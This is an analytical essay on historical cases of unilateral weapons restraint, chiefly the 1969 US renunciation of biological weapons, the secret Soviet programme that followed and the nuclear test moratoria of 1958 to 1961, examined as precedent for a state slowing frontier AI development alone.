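# Unilateral state restraint in weapons and technology as a precedent for AI

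## What unilateral restraint is and how a rival can answer it

Unilateral restraint is a state's decision to give up, suspend or cut a weapon or technology without requiring a rival to do the same. Governments took such steps many times during the Cold War and have taken more since. The subject matters again because of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. If one country alone slowed its work on these systems, others might slow down too, carry on as before, or use the time to get ahead. No country has tried this, but states have taken similar steps with germ weapons, nuclear tests, tanks and warheads, and their rivals' responses are a large part of the available evidence.

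Most of the cases come from the two Cold War rivals. The United States led NATO, an alliance with Canada and much of Western Europe, and the Soviet Union led the Warsaw Pact, its counterpart in Eastern Europe. Both built strategic nuclear weapons, such as intercontinental missiles, to threaten each other's homelands. Both also built tactical nuclear weapons for battlefield or regional use, including artillery shells, land mines and depth charges. The dividing line between the two types is a convention. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (2002), written for the US Congress, puts it at a range of 3,600 miles for land-based weapons.

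Neither government took the other's word for much, so almost every case involves verification, the ways one state checks what another has promised or declared. According to the Congressional Research Service, each side relied almost entirely on its own satellites and remote sensors during the 1970s. Starting with a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two also exchanged data and admitted each other's inspectors.

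### What counts as unilateral restraint

In *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study published by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Bidgood and Revill (2026) define unilateral initiatives as measures by one state, or by a group of states, "to reduce or eliminate weapons arsenals without necessarily demanding reciprocal action". To apply to AI, this definition needs two changes. It has to cover technologies as well as arsenals. It also has to exclude a state that will move only if its rival moves, which "without necessarily demanding" allows, because such a state takes no risk.

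Treaties are the easiest to distinguish from unilateral restraint because they bind both sides in law, spell out what each must do and usually provide for verification. *Arms Control without Treaties* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998) places informal agreements, such as a joint statement after a summit, between treaties and unilateral measures, because the two sides negotiate them and write them down but the obligation is only political. The only record of a unilateral measure may be a speech.

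Conditional offers are harder to separate from unilateral restraint, as Bunn and Holloway show with a hypothetical example about taking warheads off missiles. A president could announce that 50 warheads have come off, that more will follow, and that the rival is welcome to take similar steps. Psychologists named this strategy GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. The president could also remove 50, say nothing about reciprocity, and wait to see what the rival does before removing more, which game theorists call tit-for-tat. Or the president could offer to remove 100 if the rival removes 100. This last offer is not unilateral restraint, because no warhead is removed until the rival agrees.

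Bunn and Holloway count conditional offers as unilateral measures, and they concluded that most of the successful measures from 1953 to 1997 were conditional. They argue that a condition protects a leader from critics at home and makes the rival's response more predictable. Unconditional steps are therefore a harder test of unilateral restraint, but they are the right comparison for a country that slows AI alone.

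Some announcements of restraint depend partly on what rivals do. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared a halt to nuclear tests from 6 August 1985 to 1 January 1986, which would be extended if the United States also stopped. His predecessor Nikita Khrushchev halted tests in March 1958 but kept the right to resume if the other nuclear powers went on testing. Both halts count as unilateral restraint because the Soviet Union stopped first and accepted the disadvantage of not testing while it waited.

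Forced retrenchment is different again, because the state is not choosing to restrain itself. After Germany lost the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited its troops and outlawed its manufacture of military aircraft, submarines and tanks, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Disarmament*. Lack of money or skill can also force a state to hold back. EUNPDC eLearning, a course on arms control from the EU's non-proliferation consortium, warns that it is often unclear whether a unilateral step comes from a wish for arms control or from technical and financial trouble. In an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, the analyst Dmitry Stefanovich admits that one could argue Russia adopted its recent missile moratorium because it lacked the industry to build the missiles.

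Almost no cases would count as unilateral restraint if the motives had to be pure. Bunn and Holloway sensibly include cuts that a government makes to save money, if they reduce military power. They leave out the American decision to stop adding long-range missiles between 1966 and 1979, because the United States was fitting missiles with several warheads each in those years, and the number of warheads that could hit the Soviet Union did not fall.

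Promises about use also fall outside the definition, because a state can make one and keep all its weapons. China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first is an example, although *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock?* (Cleobury, 2024), a paper for the Singapore institute RSIS, treats it as a form of moratorium. President Richard Nixon announced both kinds of commitment in November 1969. He renounced biological weapons altogether, but the United States kept its lethal chemical weapons, and he repeated only that it would never be the first to use them.

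Restraint takes several forms. Renunciation is restraint that a state declares to be permanent. A moratorium is a declared suspension, for instance of testing, production or deployment, that the state can end when it chooses. Cleobury describes moratoria as politically but not legally binding. In a partial cut, the state gives up some of its weapons, and its rival still has to plan against the rest. A government that declares its restraint permanent is stating an intention, which a later government may not share. Destroying stocks and converting factories protects against a reversal better than the declaration does.

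### Advantages and drawbacks of acting alone

The main attraction of unilateral restraint is speed. A US president who acts alone doesn't have to agree on definitions with the other side, prepare fallback positions for negotiators or win a two-thirds vote in the Senate. START I, a treaty on strategic weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, runs to 290 pages with its associated documents, and one annex contains 124 definitions. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the follow-up treaty, START II, would have taken 16 years from the start of talks to the destruction of the last weapon, and it never came into force. US officials put together President George H.W. Bush's unilateral cuts of September 1991 in weeks.

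Acting alone is also more flexible than negotiating a treaty. Rivals rarely have matching arsenals, so negotiators can spend months or years working out how many of one weapon are worth how many of another. A state acting alone can choose a step that suits its own forces, and the rival can respond with a different one. States can act this way even when their governments are barely speaking, which is the main reason Bidgood and Revill are interested in such steps now.

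The drawback is that unilateral steps usually come without agreed verification, so the rival has to rely on its own satellites or on whatever the first state chooses to show it. A nuclear test is obvious, as Cleobury points out, but it is hard to know whether a state has stopped making plutonium or enriched uranium for warheads, or is quietly preparing to resume tests. The rival may also have no clear text to check against. After the cuts of 1991, the presidents' speeches remained the main record of what each side had promised, and the Congressional Research Service found little public data on how many weapons either side had eliminated.

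A state can also reverse a unilateral step about as easily as it took it. Officials under President George W. Bush saw this as a merit in 2001, when he announced cuts in strategic warheads outside any treaty. The Congressional Research Service observed that Russia might feel threatened by this freedom to reverse the cuts. EUNPDC eLearning raises the more cynical possibility that a state may use restraint to keep its opponent idle until its own capabilities have grown, then lift the restriction when that gives it the greatest advantage. Cleobury answers that moratoria become harder to abandon over time, because a major power that resumed testing after decades without tests would suffer much more political damage than it would have at the start.

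A step that is easier to undo is therefore less risky for the first state, but it also gives the rival less reason to believe in it. Governments have often dismissed such steps as propaganda. Bidgood and Revill advise states that want a response to choose measures that are costly and difficult to reverse. Such measures are more convincing, but harder for a government to accept when it is unsure of its rival.

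### The rival's decision

To sort the rival's possible answers, let *V* be the value of a weapon to the rival, as its leaders judge it, and let *C* be the cost of building and keeping it, in the same units. *V* includes everything the leaders want from the weapon, such as security, prestige or something to trade away later. The rival holds the weapon when *V* exceeds *C* and goes without it when *V* is less than *C*.

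Now compare two versions of the same year. In one, the first state carries on, and the weapon is worth *V*₀ to the rival. In the other, the first state stops, and the weapon is worth *V*₁. The cost is the same in both. Restraint changes the rival's choice only when *C* lies between *V*₀ and *V*₁:

- following: *V*₀ > *C* > *V*₁
- exploitation: *V*₁ > *C* > *V*₀

With a cost of 5, the possibilities look like this. The numbers are invented, and nobody can measure such values with any precision.

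| Value if the first state carries on | Value if the first state stops | What the rival does | Effect of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | Would have held the weapon, now gives it up | Following |
| 3 | 8 | Would have gone without, now holds it | Exploitation |
| 8 | 6 | Holds it either way | None |
| 3 | 4 | Goes without either way | None |

The weapon's value to the rival could plausibly fall from 8 to 3 if the rival holds it mainly because the first state does, either to deter that state or to avoid looking second-rate. Diplomatic pressure on the rival to stop too can also lower the value. A rise from 3 to 8 is plausible when the weapon is most useful against an opponent who lacks it, since being the only state with the weapon may be worth far more than being one of two.

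The value may also barely change, because the rival wants the weapon for use against somebody else or because its own armed forces insist on having it. American analysts argued about this around 2001, when they debated missile defence. Some feared that if the United States dropped the treaty limiting such defences, China would build more missiles to get through them, then India would respond to China, and Pakistan to India. According to the Congressional Research Service, others thought that China might modernise its forces whatever Washington did, and that India and Pakistan were mostly concerned with each other. The two groups disagreed about whether *V*₀ and *V*₁ differed.

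Because *V* is the rival's own judgement, the rival's beliefs about the restraint matter as much as the restraint itself. If the rival's leaders think the first state is cheating, even complete and honest disarmament leaves the weapon worth as much to them as before, which is why verification matters. A moratorium that everyone expects to end next spring will also change *V* less than demolishing the only factory would.

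The same calculation applies to each additional batch of weapons. A rival might keep its first hundred warheads in any circumstances but still drop its plan for the next hundred. It can also exploit the restraint by keeping old weapons it would otherwise have scrapped.

### What the rival would have done anyway

Historians can see what the rival did after the first state stopped, but they have to infer what it would have done if the first state had continued. The order of events doesn't show whether stopping changed what the rival did.

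A rival can appear to respond to restraint that had no effect on it. Suppose the weapon is worth 8 to the rival whether or not the first state stops, and a budget crisis raises the cost from 5 to 9. If the rival scraps the weapon a month after the first state does, this looks like following, although the rival would have scrapped it anyway. The rival can also appear to exploit the restraint if the cost stays at 5 and a factory it ordered four years earlier opens a month after the first state stops. Both states may also be reacting to a common cause, such as a new weapon that makes the old one obsolete.

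When Bush invited the Soviet Union to pull back its tactical nuclear weapons in September 1991, Moscow was already withdrawing them from the Soviet republics outside Russia, according to Bunn and Holloway. Bush's speech cannot have started those withdrawals, though it may have sped them up.

Bidgood and Revill find that responses to unilateral steps often come late and by indirect routes, so a year without a response does not prove that a step failed. But the longer the gap, the more other events could explain the rival's change of course.

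Each case therefore requires asking what the rival would have done anyway. Dates help a little, but better evidence comes from the plans and budgets the rival's officials drew up before the step and what they wrote to one another just after it. Some of this evidence survives for the Soviet Union, including the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, which Bidgood and Revill use. Where no such record exists, we can only make an informed guess about whether the rival followed the restraint or exploited it.

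### The main cases

The table lists steps by the United States, the Soviet Union and its successor states. It includes Ukraine, even though Ukraine acted by treaty, because other governments have drawn lessons from its choice. Ukraine's step is an example of nuclear rollback, which means ending a nuclear weapons programme or giving up weapons already held. Sweden, Switzerland, South Africa and Libya also ended nuclear weapons programmes. Both Cold War rivals at some point stopped making chemical weapons, and several governments have restricted civilian technologies at home.

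| Date | State | Step | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–61 | Soviet Union | Cuts of more than two million troops | Partial cut |
| March 1958 | Soviet Union | Halt to nuclear tests | Moratorium |
| June 1963 | United States | Halt to nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Moratorium |
| November 1969 | United States | End of biological weapons | Renunciation |
| August 1985 | Soviet Union | Halt to nuclear tests | Moratorium |
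| December 1988 | Soviet Union | Cut of 500,000 troops over two years | Partial cut |
| September 1991 | United States | Withdrawal of most tactical nuclear weapons | Partial cut |
| October 1991 | Soviet Union | One-year halt to nuclear tests | Moratorium |
| Late 1994 | Ukraine | Entry into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state | Nuclear rollback, by treaty |
| February 2019 | Russia | No deployment of intermediate-range missiles in any region before American ones arrive there | Moratorium |
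| 2022 | United States | No destructive tests of ground-launched missiles against satellites | Moratorium |

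## Permanent renunciation and secret exploitation in biological weapons

In November 1969 the United States gave up biological weapons permanently and asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return. The Soviet Union signed a treaty against these weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme until it was the largest in history. Such an expansion by a rival is perhaps the worst outcome a state risks when it gives up a weapon alone, but the American decision may not have caused this one. The Soviet Union already had biological weapons in 1969 and might have built the larger programme even if the United States had kept its own.

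### What the United States held in 1969

Biological weapons use living microorganisms to cause disease in people, animals or crops. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes an American arsenal with two lethal agents, the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia. Three more agents were meant to incapacitate people with brucellosis, Q fever or Venezuelan equine encephalitis, and two fungi were meant to attack wheat and rice. The army had also developed two toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce. They were botulinum toxin, which kills, and a bacterial toxin that makes people too ill to fight. Scientists worked on the agents at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the army tested them in the open air in Utah, and a plant in Arkansas produced them and loaded them into bombs and spray tanks.

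The stockpile was fairly small. It included just over 200 pounds of anthrax, according to Wampler (2001) in *The September 11th Sourcebooks*, a collection of declassified documents. The agents did not keep for long, so the army replaced them every year. Closing the plant would therefore have depleted the arsenal even if nobody had destroyed the stocks.

Officially, the United States kept its lethal agents to deter a biological attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed. It also reserved the option of using incapacitating and anti-crop agents first, with the president's approval, though Tucker and Mahan call this policy uncertain and poorly defined. In 1969 the National Security Council staff complained that there was "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on chemical or biological weapons.

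Bidgood and Revill report that long series of tests on land and at sea had convinced the army that it could carry out a large-scale biological attack. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, observes that Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had come to fruition. But the armed forces had shown little enthusiasm for the results. Officers tended to be uneasy about biological weapons, and doctrine was hard to write because the effect of an attack depended so much on how well the enemy had prepared.

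### The review of 1969

By early 1969 the American government faced growing criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Soviet diplomats called it "a crime against humanity". Five thousand people signed a petition demanding a full review of policy on chemical and biological weapons. Open-air tests of the nerve agent VX and the army's dumping of chemical weapons at sea also caused scandals at home. Nearly all of these complaints were about chemicals, but they included biological weapons too, partly because officials and the public discussed the two together as "CBW".

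On 30 April the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review because he expected the criticism to get worse. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one on 28 May. He told the State and Defense departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the president's science adviser to study the threat from other countries' weapons and the usefulness of America's own. They also had to say whether the United States should ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war.

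The Pentagon was late with its contribution, and Kissinger moved the deadline to 5 October, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department guide to the papers. Officials from several departments jointly wrote a paper setting out the options, with arguments for and against each. On 30 October a review group chaired by Kissinger met for 90 minutes and asked for seven changes. The minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), list participants from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA as well as the civilian departments. The revised paper, about fifty pages long, went to the full council, which met on 18 November.

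The paper considered whether the United States should keep lethal biological weapons, whether it should keep incapacitating ones, and, if it kept only a research programme, whether that should include offensive work or be limited to defence. It dealt with chemical weapons separately, which made it easier to give up one kind of weapon and keep the other.

The most damaging assessment came from the President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists. Bidgood and Revill, citing Tucker and Mahan's study, report that the committee found biological agents slower to act, less reliable in the field, less predictable and less stable in storage than chemical ones. It saw little use for them on the battlefield and only limited use for deterrence or retaliation. It recommended that the United States stop producing them, destroy its stocks and keep a defensive programme.

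Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pressed these recommendations on Kissinger in a letter of 22 October. He also wanted Nixon to publicize the decision widely if he made it, because inconsistent policy had left what DuBridge called a "large reservoir of skepticism, cynicism, and incredulity". The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a former colleague of Kissinger's, had been sending Kissinger studies that also argued that the weapons carried high risks and had limited uses.

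### Why Nixon gave them up

The declassified papers are good evidence of motive, since the officials who wrote them expected them to stay secret. In the minutes of 18 November, which Bidgood and Revill quote, the council judged that the "military retaliatory value" of biological weapons was "not great". The United States could still retaliate against a biological attack with its large nuclear arsenal, which was far more reliable than biological weapons. It also kept its chemical weapons, which the council thought important partly as a deterrent.

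US officials also worried that the weapons might spread. As early as 1964 the CIA had reported that any reasonably modern state, and many poorer ones, faced few obstacles to acquiring at least some chemical or biological weapons. This gave Washington a reason to discourage their development. The United States, with thousands of nuclear warheads, had little to gain from a cheap weapon of mass killing that could greatly strengthen a country with none. By perfecting such weapons, it risked showing other countries how useful they might be.

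The political reasons were at least as pressing. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger in late October that his delegation would face considerable difficulty if the policy stayed unsettled. A group of non-aligned countries was promoting a resolution interpreting the Geneva Protocol to cover tear gas and herbicides. Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. This suited Washington because it could support disarmament without reopening the argument over Vietnam.

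Nixon does not seem to have had moral objections to the weapons. He left the decision out of his memoirs and was privately dismissive of the treaty that resulted from it. But he wanted a reputation as a peacemaker. According to Wampler, the day after the announcement Nixon had Kissinger brief the White House staff on it and say that Lyndon Johnson, Nixon's predecessor, could not have achieved the same.

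None of these motives depended on what the Soviet Union did. The State Department and the civilian head of the Pentagon both favoured ending all but defensive research. The other cases also bear on how typical this is of the weapons that states give up.

### The announcement and its gaps

Nixon announced the decision on 25 November 1969. He said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and he renounced all of them, including those designed only to incapacitate. The formal order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), confined the biological programme to defensive research and required Laird to recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Nixon also backed the aims of the British draft treaty and promised to send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. He did not discuss the decision with Moscow first, although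 Kissinger told the British ambassador about it the day before.

The first of the order's two weaknesses was an exception for defence, which let officials do whatever research into "offensive aspects" they needed to work out what defences were required. This was reasonable, because nobody can design a vaccine or a detector without some idea of the attack. But from outside, defensive research into how to spread anthrax can look much like weapons research.

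The second weakness was that nobody had decided what to do about toxins, which are chemicals but come from living things. The American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of the incapacitating toxin. Within weeks the *New York Times* reported that government departments disagreed about whether toxins counted as chemical or biological weapons. Michael Guhin of Kissinger's staff advised classing them as chemicals and deciding whether to keep them based on how useful they were, while the Joint Chiefs thought only the incapacitating toxin was worth further research. In February 1970 Nixon gave up toxins as well.

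The army began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities in July 1971, in public and with wide press coverage. The government also published reports on its remaining research and hosted the Soviet health minister at a converted site. Diplomats now call this demonstrative verification, meaning that a state shows its rival evidence of restraint when no treaty requires it to.

The CIA kept a small stock of its own against Nixon's orders, including 100 grams of anthrax as well as smallpox and botulism germs. A Senate committee under Frank Church exposed it in 1975. The stock was militarily trivial compared with the arsenal the army had destroyed, but it showed that a president's order did not guarantee that every agency would comply.

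### The treaty of 1972

The Soviet Union had insisted until then on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. A chemical ban would have been far harder for Washington to accept, so this demand blocked agreement on either. In August 1970, nine months after Nixon's announcement, American diplomats reported signs that Moscow might accept a separate biological ban. By March 1971 it had submitted its own draft. One of Kissinger's aides called this a "substantial shift toward our position".

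The two governments then took over the negotiations from Britain and presented identical texts on 5 August 1971. These became the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972. It forbids states to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons but allows work for defensive and other peaceful purposes. More than 100 other states signed it.

The renunciation did not produce the treaty alone. Bidgood and Revill list other reasons Soviet leaders wanted better relations with Washington, such as their worsening quarrel with China and the cost of the arms race. Both sides also cared more about the talks on nuclear missiles, and a biological treaty was an easy way to show progress. Still, a separate ban would have been difficult to negotiate while the United States was making the weapons. Nixon's decision removed that obstacle, and the Soviet Union changed its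 position soon afterwards.

The speed of the negotiations led to a weak treaty. Bidgood and Revill cite the historian Nicholas Sims, who thought that the two superpowers had "gutted" the British draft. The convention has no inspectors and no routine checks. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments later tried to add monitoring, but the United States rejected the resulting draft in July 2001, arguing that the protocol could not reliably detect cheating and might expose defensive research and business secrets.

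The Soviet Union followed the American example only in law. In 1972 it promised to give up the same weapons, which it probably would not have done if Nixon had kept the American ones. But it did not give them up.

### The secret Soviet programme

Soon after signing the convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian enterprise that made vaccines and other medical products. It did some of this work, but its main purpose was to develop biological weapons under that cover. It ran a network of institutes and factories and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Its scientists tried to make the germs that cause plague, anthrax and other diseases hardier and more resistant to antibiotics, and its factories prepared to produce agents in bulk if war came. The defence ministry also kept its own laboratories.

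An accident at one of those military laboratories first exposed the programme. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a site in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people who lived or worked downwind. Wampler calls it the deadliest accident in any Cold War biological weapons programme. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Carter administration challenged Moscow about it, and Mauroni (2014), in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, reprints telegrams from the exchange. The Soviet explanation was hard to disprove from abroad because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock and the convention gave nobody a right to inspect the site.

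Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain near the end of the Cold War. Ken Alibek, once the organisation's second-in-command, later moved to the United States. After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk, where he had been Communist Party chief at the time. He ordered the work to stop, but Russia has never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspection.

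### Did the renunciation cause the expansion?

Only weapons that the Soviet Union would not otherwise have built count as exploitation. This excludes the programme it already had in 1969, when, as Tucker and Mahan note, both countries possessed advanced biological weapons. The programme's later expansion still needs explaining.

One can reasonably argue that Nixon's renunciation caused the secret Soviet build-up. Germ weapons work best against an unprepared enemy, and a country that has closed its offensive programme can't reply in kind and may gradually lose track of what an attacker could do. A Soviet planner who believed Nixon might well have decided that the weapons had become more valuable, since the Soviet Union would soon be the only superpower to have them. The timing also fits this explanation.

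But the planner has to believe Nixon, and many Soviet officials apparently did not. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, whose history of the Soviet programme Bidgood and Revill quote, interviewed Sergei Rogov, the head of a Moscow institute that studied the United States. He told them that the Soviet military of the time would not have believed American assurances, whatever the Americans did to prove them. If so, the renunciation barely changed how much the military valued the weapons.

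This testimony deserves some caution because Rogov was a civilian who spoke years later, and because disbelief is a convenient excuse for breaking a treaty. Leitenberg and Zilinskas also conclude that Soviet diplomats and spies certainly followed the public reports of the American destruction work, so they had evidence that Nixon meant what he said. Perhaps the diplomats believed him and the generals did not, or the generals found it useful to doubt him.

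Soviet officials had some grounds for suspicion. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme had claimed that spraying brucellosis bacteria over the Soviet Union could stop an invasion of Western Europe. The exception for defensive research also left room for doubt, and Russian authors still maintain that offensive work continued after 1969. Wampler also counts the CIA's secret stock among the likely motives for the Soviet programme. But the Senate exposed the stock in 1975, when the Soviet expansion was already under way, so the discovery may have confirmed Soviet suspicions but cannot have prompted the expansion.

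American intelligence may have made the problem worse. During the Cold War it used double agents to feed Moscow false information about secret weapons research. The best-known operation concerned nerve gas. Some accounts, based on thinner evidence, describe a similar operation to make Soviet intelligence believe the Americans were still secretly working on germ weapons. If these accounts are true, one part of the American government was undermining another part's expensive effort to prove that the work had stopped. The fault would then lie with the deception, which a country could avoid when renouncing a weapon.

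Soviet scientists had their own reasons to want a bigger programme. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind after the state suppressed genetics for decades, and in the early 1970s researchers abroad were learning to move genes between organisms. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist at the Academy of Sciences, argued to the country's leaders that the new methods could produce better weapons. Military money would also pay for modern laboratories. His argument would have worked at least as well if the Americans had kept their programme, and possibly better, because he could have pointed to it as a rival.

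The treaty's lack of verification made cheating much safer for the Soviet Union, though it did not provide a motive to build the weapons. Inspections might have exposed factories far too large for the vaccines they supposedly made. Nixon's decision is indirectly linked to this, since it helped to produce the treaty, which reassured other countries. Even so, it is hard to argue that the treaty made the programme possible, because Soviet leaders had hidden their biological weapons before the treaty existed and had to disguise them more carefully after 1972.

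The Soviet expansion would probably have happened anyway. The Soviet Union already had a programme, scientists with projects to promote and officers who assumed that the Americans were cheating, and none of this depended on what Nixon did. This is uncertain because Russia keeps the military's files closed. A document showing that Soviet planners welcomed the American withdrawal as an opportunity would change this judgement. The case is strong evidence that a rival may fail to follow and may lie about it, but much weaker evidence that restraint makes a rival build more.

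### What the United States lost and gained

The Soviet violation left Americans exposed to weapons that were more numerous and more advanced than their government knew. The danger outlasted the Cold War, and in 2001 Wampler judged that what remained of the Soviet programme was at least as serious a problem as control of Russia's nuclear weapons. But this danger came mostly from the Soviet programme itself, and the United States would not have removed it by keeping its own germ weapons. A stock of American anthrax could not protect anyone from Soviet plague, so it could only have helped by deterring an attack, and the United States had nuclear weapons for that.

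Mauroni disagrees with this view of deterrence. He argues that chemical and biological weapons provided a buffer between conventional and nuclear war, giving a president a way to respond to a lesser attack without a nuclear strike. This is a fair argument against relying on nuclear weapons for everything. It has less force against the 1969 renunciation, because the United States kept its chemical weapons, which could fill the same gap with more predictable results.

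A more plausible loss was knowledge, because Americans who no longer designed biological weapons could easily underestimate what Soviet scientists were doing. The State Department had seen this danger in 1969, when it advised keeping a research programme partly to guard against technological surprise. The exception for defensive research addressed this danger, but it also gave Moscow something to be suspicious about.

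Some of the gains came slowly. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's documents explains that the renunciation was meant to prepare the way for Senate approval of both the Geneva Protocol and a biological weapons treaty. The Senate approved neither in Nixon's first term. The decision helped the administration abroad sooner. In 1970 the Swedish disarmament negotiator Alva Myrdal, no admirer of the superpowers, called it the only true disarmament measure since the Second World War to have eliminated weapons from arsenals.

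The larger gain was a rule that applied to everybody. Before 1969, a government considering germ weapons could point out that the United States had them. After 1972, it would have to break an international ban, or stay outside one that most countries had joined, to acquire a weapon that the richest military power had publicly rejected. Nobody knows how many programmes this prevented. The ban did not stop the Soviet Union, which was determined to cheat, but it forced the Soviet programme into hiding and gave Yeltsin a clear obligation to return to. In return, the United States had given up a small stockpile that its advisers thought it could do without.

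## Temporary suspension of nuclear tests

Halting nuclear tests is a smaller step than giving up a weapon, as Nixon did with biological weapons in 1969, because the state keeps its whole arsenal. But designers need tests to prove new types of warhead, so a country that stops may fall behind one that continues. A test halt is easier to verify than a promise not to make biological weapons. Other countries can collect radioactive debris from tests in the open air and detect the tremors from underground tests, although a small underground test can look like an earthquake.

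The Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing unilaterally in 1958, 1985 and 1991. The United States joined the first suspension after seven months, refused to join the second, and joined the third after a year.

### The Soviet halt of March 1958

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain between 1953 and 1958. An American bomb tested in 1954 had about a thousand times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Protests against testing spread around the world, and the three governments began to see an advantage in being the first to stop.

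The United States nearly suspended large nuclear tests unilaterally in 1956. Steiner's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election* describes a State Department plan from August of that year to halt them for a year without waiting for Moscow. The plan would have had very little effect on American testing, because the United States had no Pacific tests planned for well over a year. But Adlai Stevenson, President Dwight Eisenhower's opponent in that year's election, had called for a moratorium in April, and he did so again on 5 September. Eisenhower rejected the plan because he did not want to champion his opponent's idea. He told voters that a one-sided halt would be foolish, since the United States needed months to prepare new tests and the Soviet Union could make great advances in the meantime.

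The Soviet Union timed its halt in much the same way, announcing it on 31 March 1958, just after finishing its own test series and just before a long-planned American series in the Pacific. Eisenhower was furious and complained to Khrushchev that the Soviets had promised the halt in "bold headlines" but reserved the right to resume testing in "small type".

McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, finds the Soviet proposal puzzling because the United States led in nuclear technology and a halt would tend to preserve that lead. State Department analysts suggested at the time that a ban might be an easy way for Moscow to keep the bomb from America's European allies, because countries without one could not develop it without testing. A ban would also, they suggested, help Moscow resist Chinese requests for nuclear weapons.

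American officials disagreed about whether to join in. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, argued that the country would have to abandon some of its weapons research and that a halt without agreed controls would put it at a "distinct disadvantage". A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that the United States would be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year and could safely stop. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, was more concerned about opinion abroad and warned that the country risked "moral isolation" if it insisted on testing.

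Eisenhower let the Pacific test series go ahead and enlarged it in case he decided to stop testing afterwards. On 22 August, a few days after it ended, he offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same and all three began negotiating a permanent ban.

All three then rushed to test before the deadline. The Soviet Union resumed on 20 September, less than six months after its halt began, and Moscow radio said the American tests had forced the resumption. According to TIME's *The Atom*, a news report from that autumn, American experts believed a full test series took 18 months to prepare, so Soviet planning must have begun before the March announcement. McDonnell counts 17 Soviet tests in September and October and two more in the first days of November, after the deadline. Eisenhower decided to overlook the last two.

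The Soviet Union's unilateral halt had already failed before the parallel one began, but it probably helped to bring the parallel one about. Eisenhower's government had offered a two-year suspension in 1957, but only in exchange for an end to the production of nuclear material for weapons. After March 1958 it dropped that demand, largely because continued testing had become embarrassing. The United States followed the Soviet example only in a limited sense, because it already wanted to stop on the right terms and the Soviet halt led it to accept easier ones.

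### Earthquakes and inspections

When the negotiations opened in Geneva, experts from both sides had reported that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT). But new data from the American underground tests of October 1958 suggested that the true limit was about 20 kilotons. By July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser was warning him that about 1,715 tremors a year in the Soviet Union might need inspection. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, also theorised that a large underground cavern could muffle an explosion. Hiding a ten-kiloton explosion this way would have required a cavern of about a million cubic metres.

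Much of the alarm was mistaken. Burr and Montford report that air force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and that nobody found the error for several years because the analysts' work was so secret. Soviet scientists had challenged the numbers at the time, but the Americans had little reason to trust them, because the Soviet delegation had orders to reject any evidence that supported intrusive inspections, and some of its members accepted in private what they denied in public.

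The halt meanwhile depended on increasingly loose promises. In August 1959 Eisenhower extended the American suspension to the end of the year, against the wishes of the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. At the end of December he announced that the United States was free to resume testing but would not do so for the time being. He had also approved a few experiments for January that at least strained the spirit of the halt, although their nuclear yield was less than one pound of TNT.

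France had never joined the testing halt. It exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960, which raised the question of what the Soviet Union had promised. TIME reported in 1959 that Moscow would not test until another country did, in which case the French test released it from its promise. McDonnell describes a narrower promise not to test as long as the United States and Britain did not, and neither had resumed when the Soviet Union broke the halt. Soviet leaders waited 18 months after the first French explosion, so French testing looks more like an excuse than a cause.

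### The Soviet resumption of September 1961

The halt continued into John F. Kennedy's presidency, but by the summer of 1961 neither government expected it to last. When Kennedy met Khrushchev in Vienna in June, Khrushchev renewed his threat to cut off Western access to West Berlin and refused to allow more than three inspections a year. On his return, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the main question was how to leave the talks "so that the Soviets would seem to be responsible". Early in August he said that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon", but he was holding back, mainly because of opinion at the United Nations.

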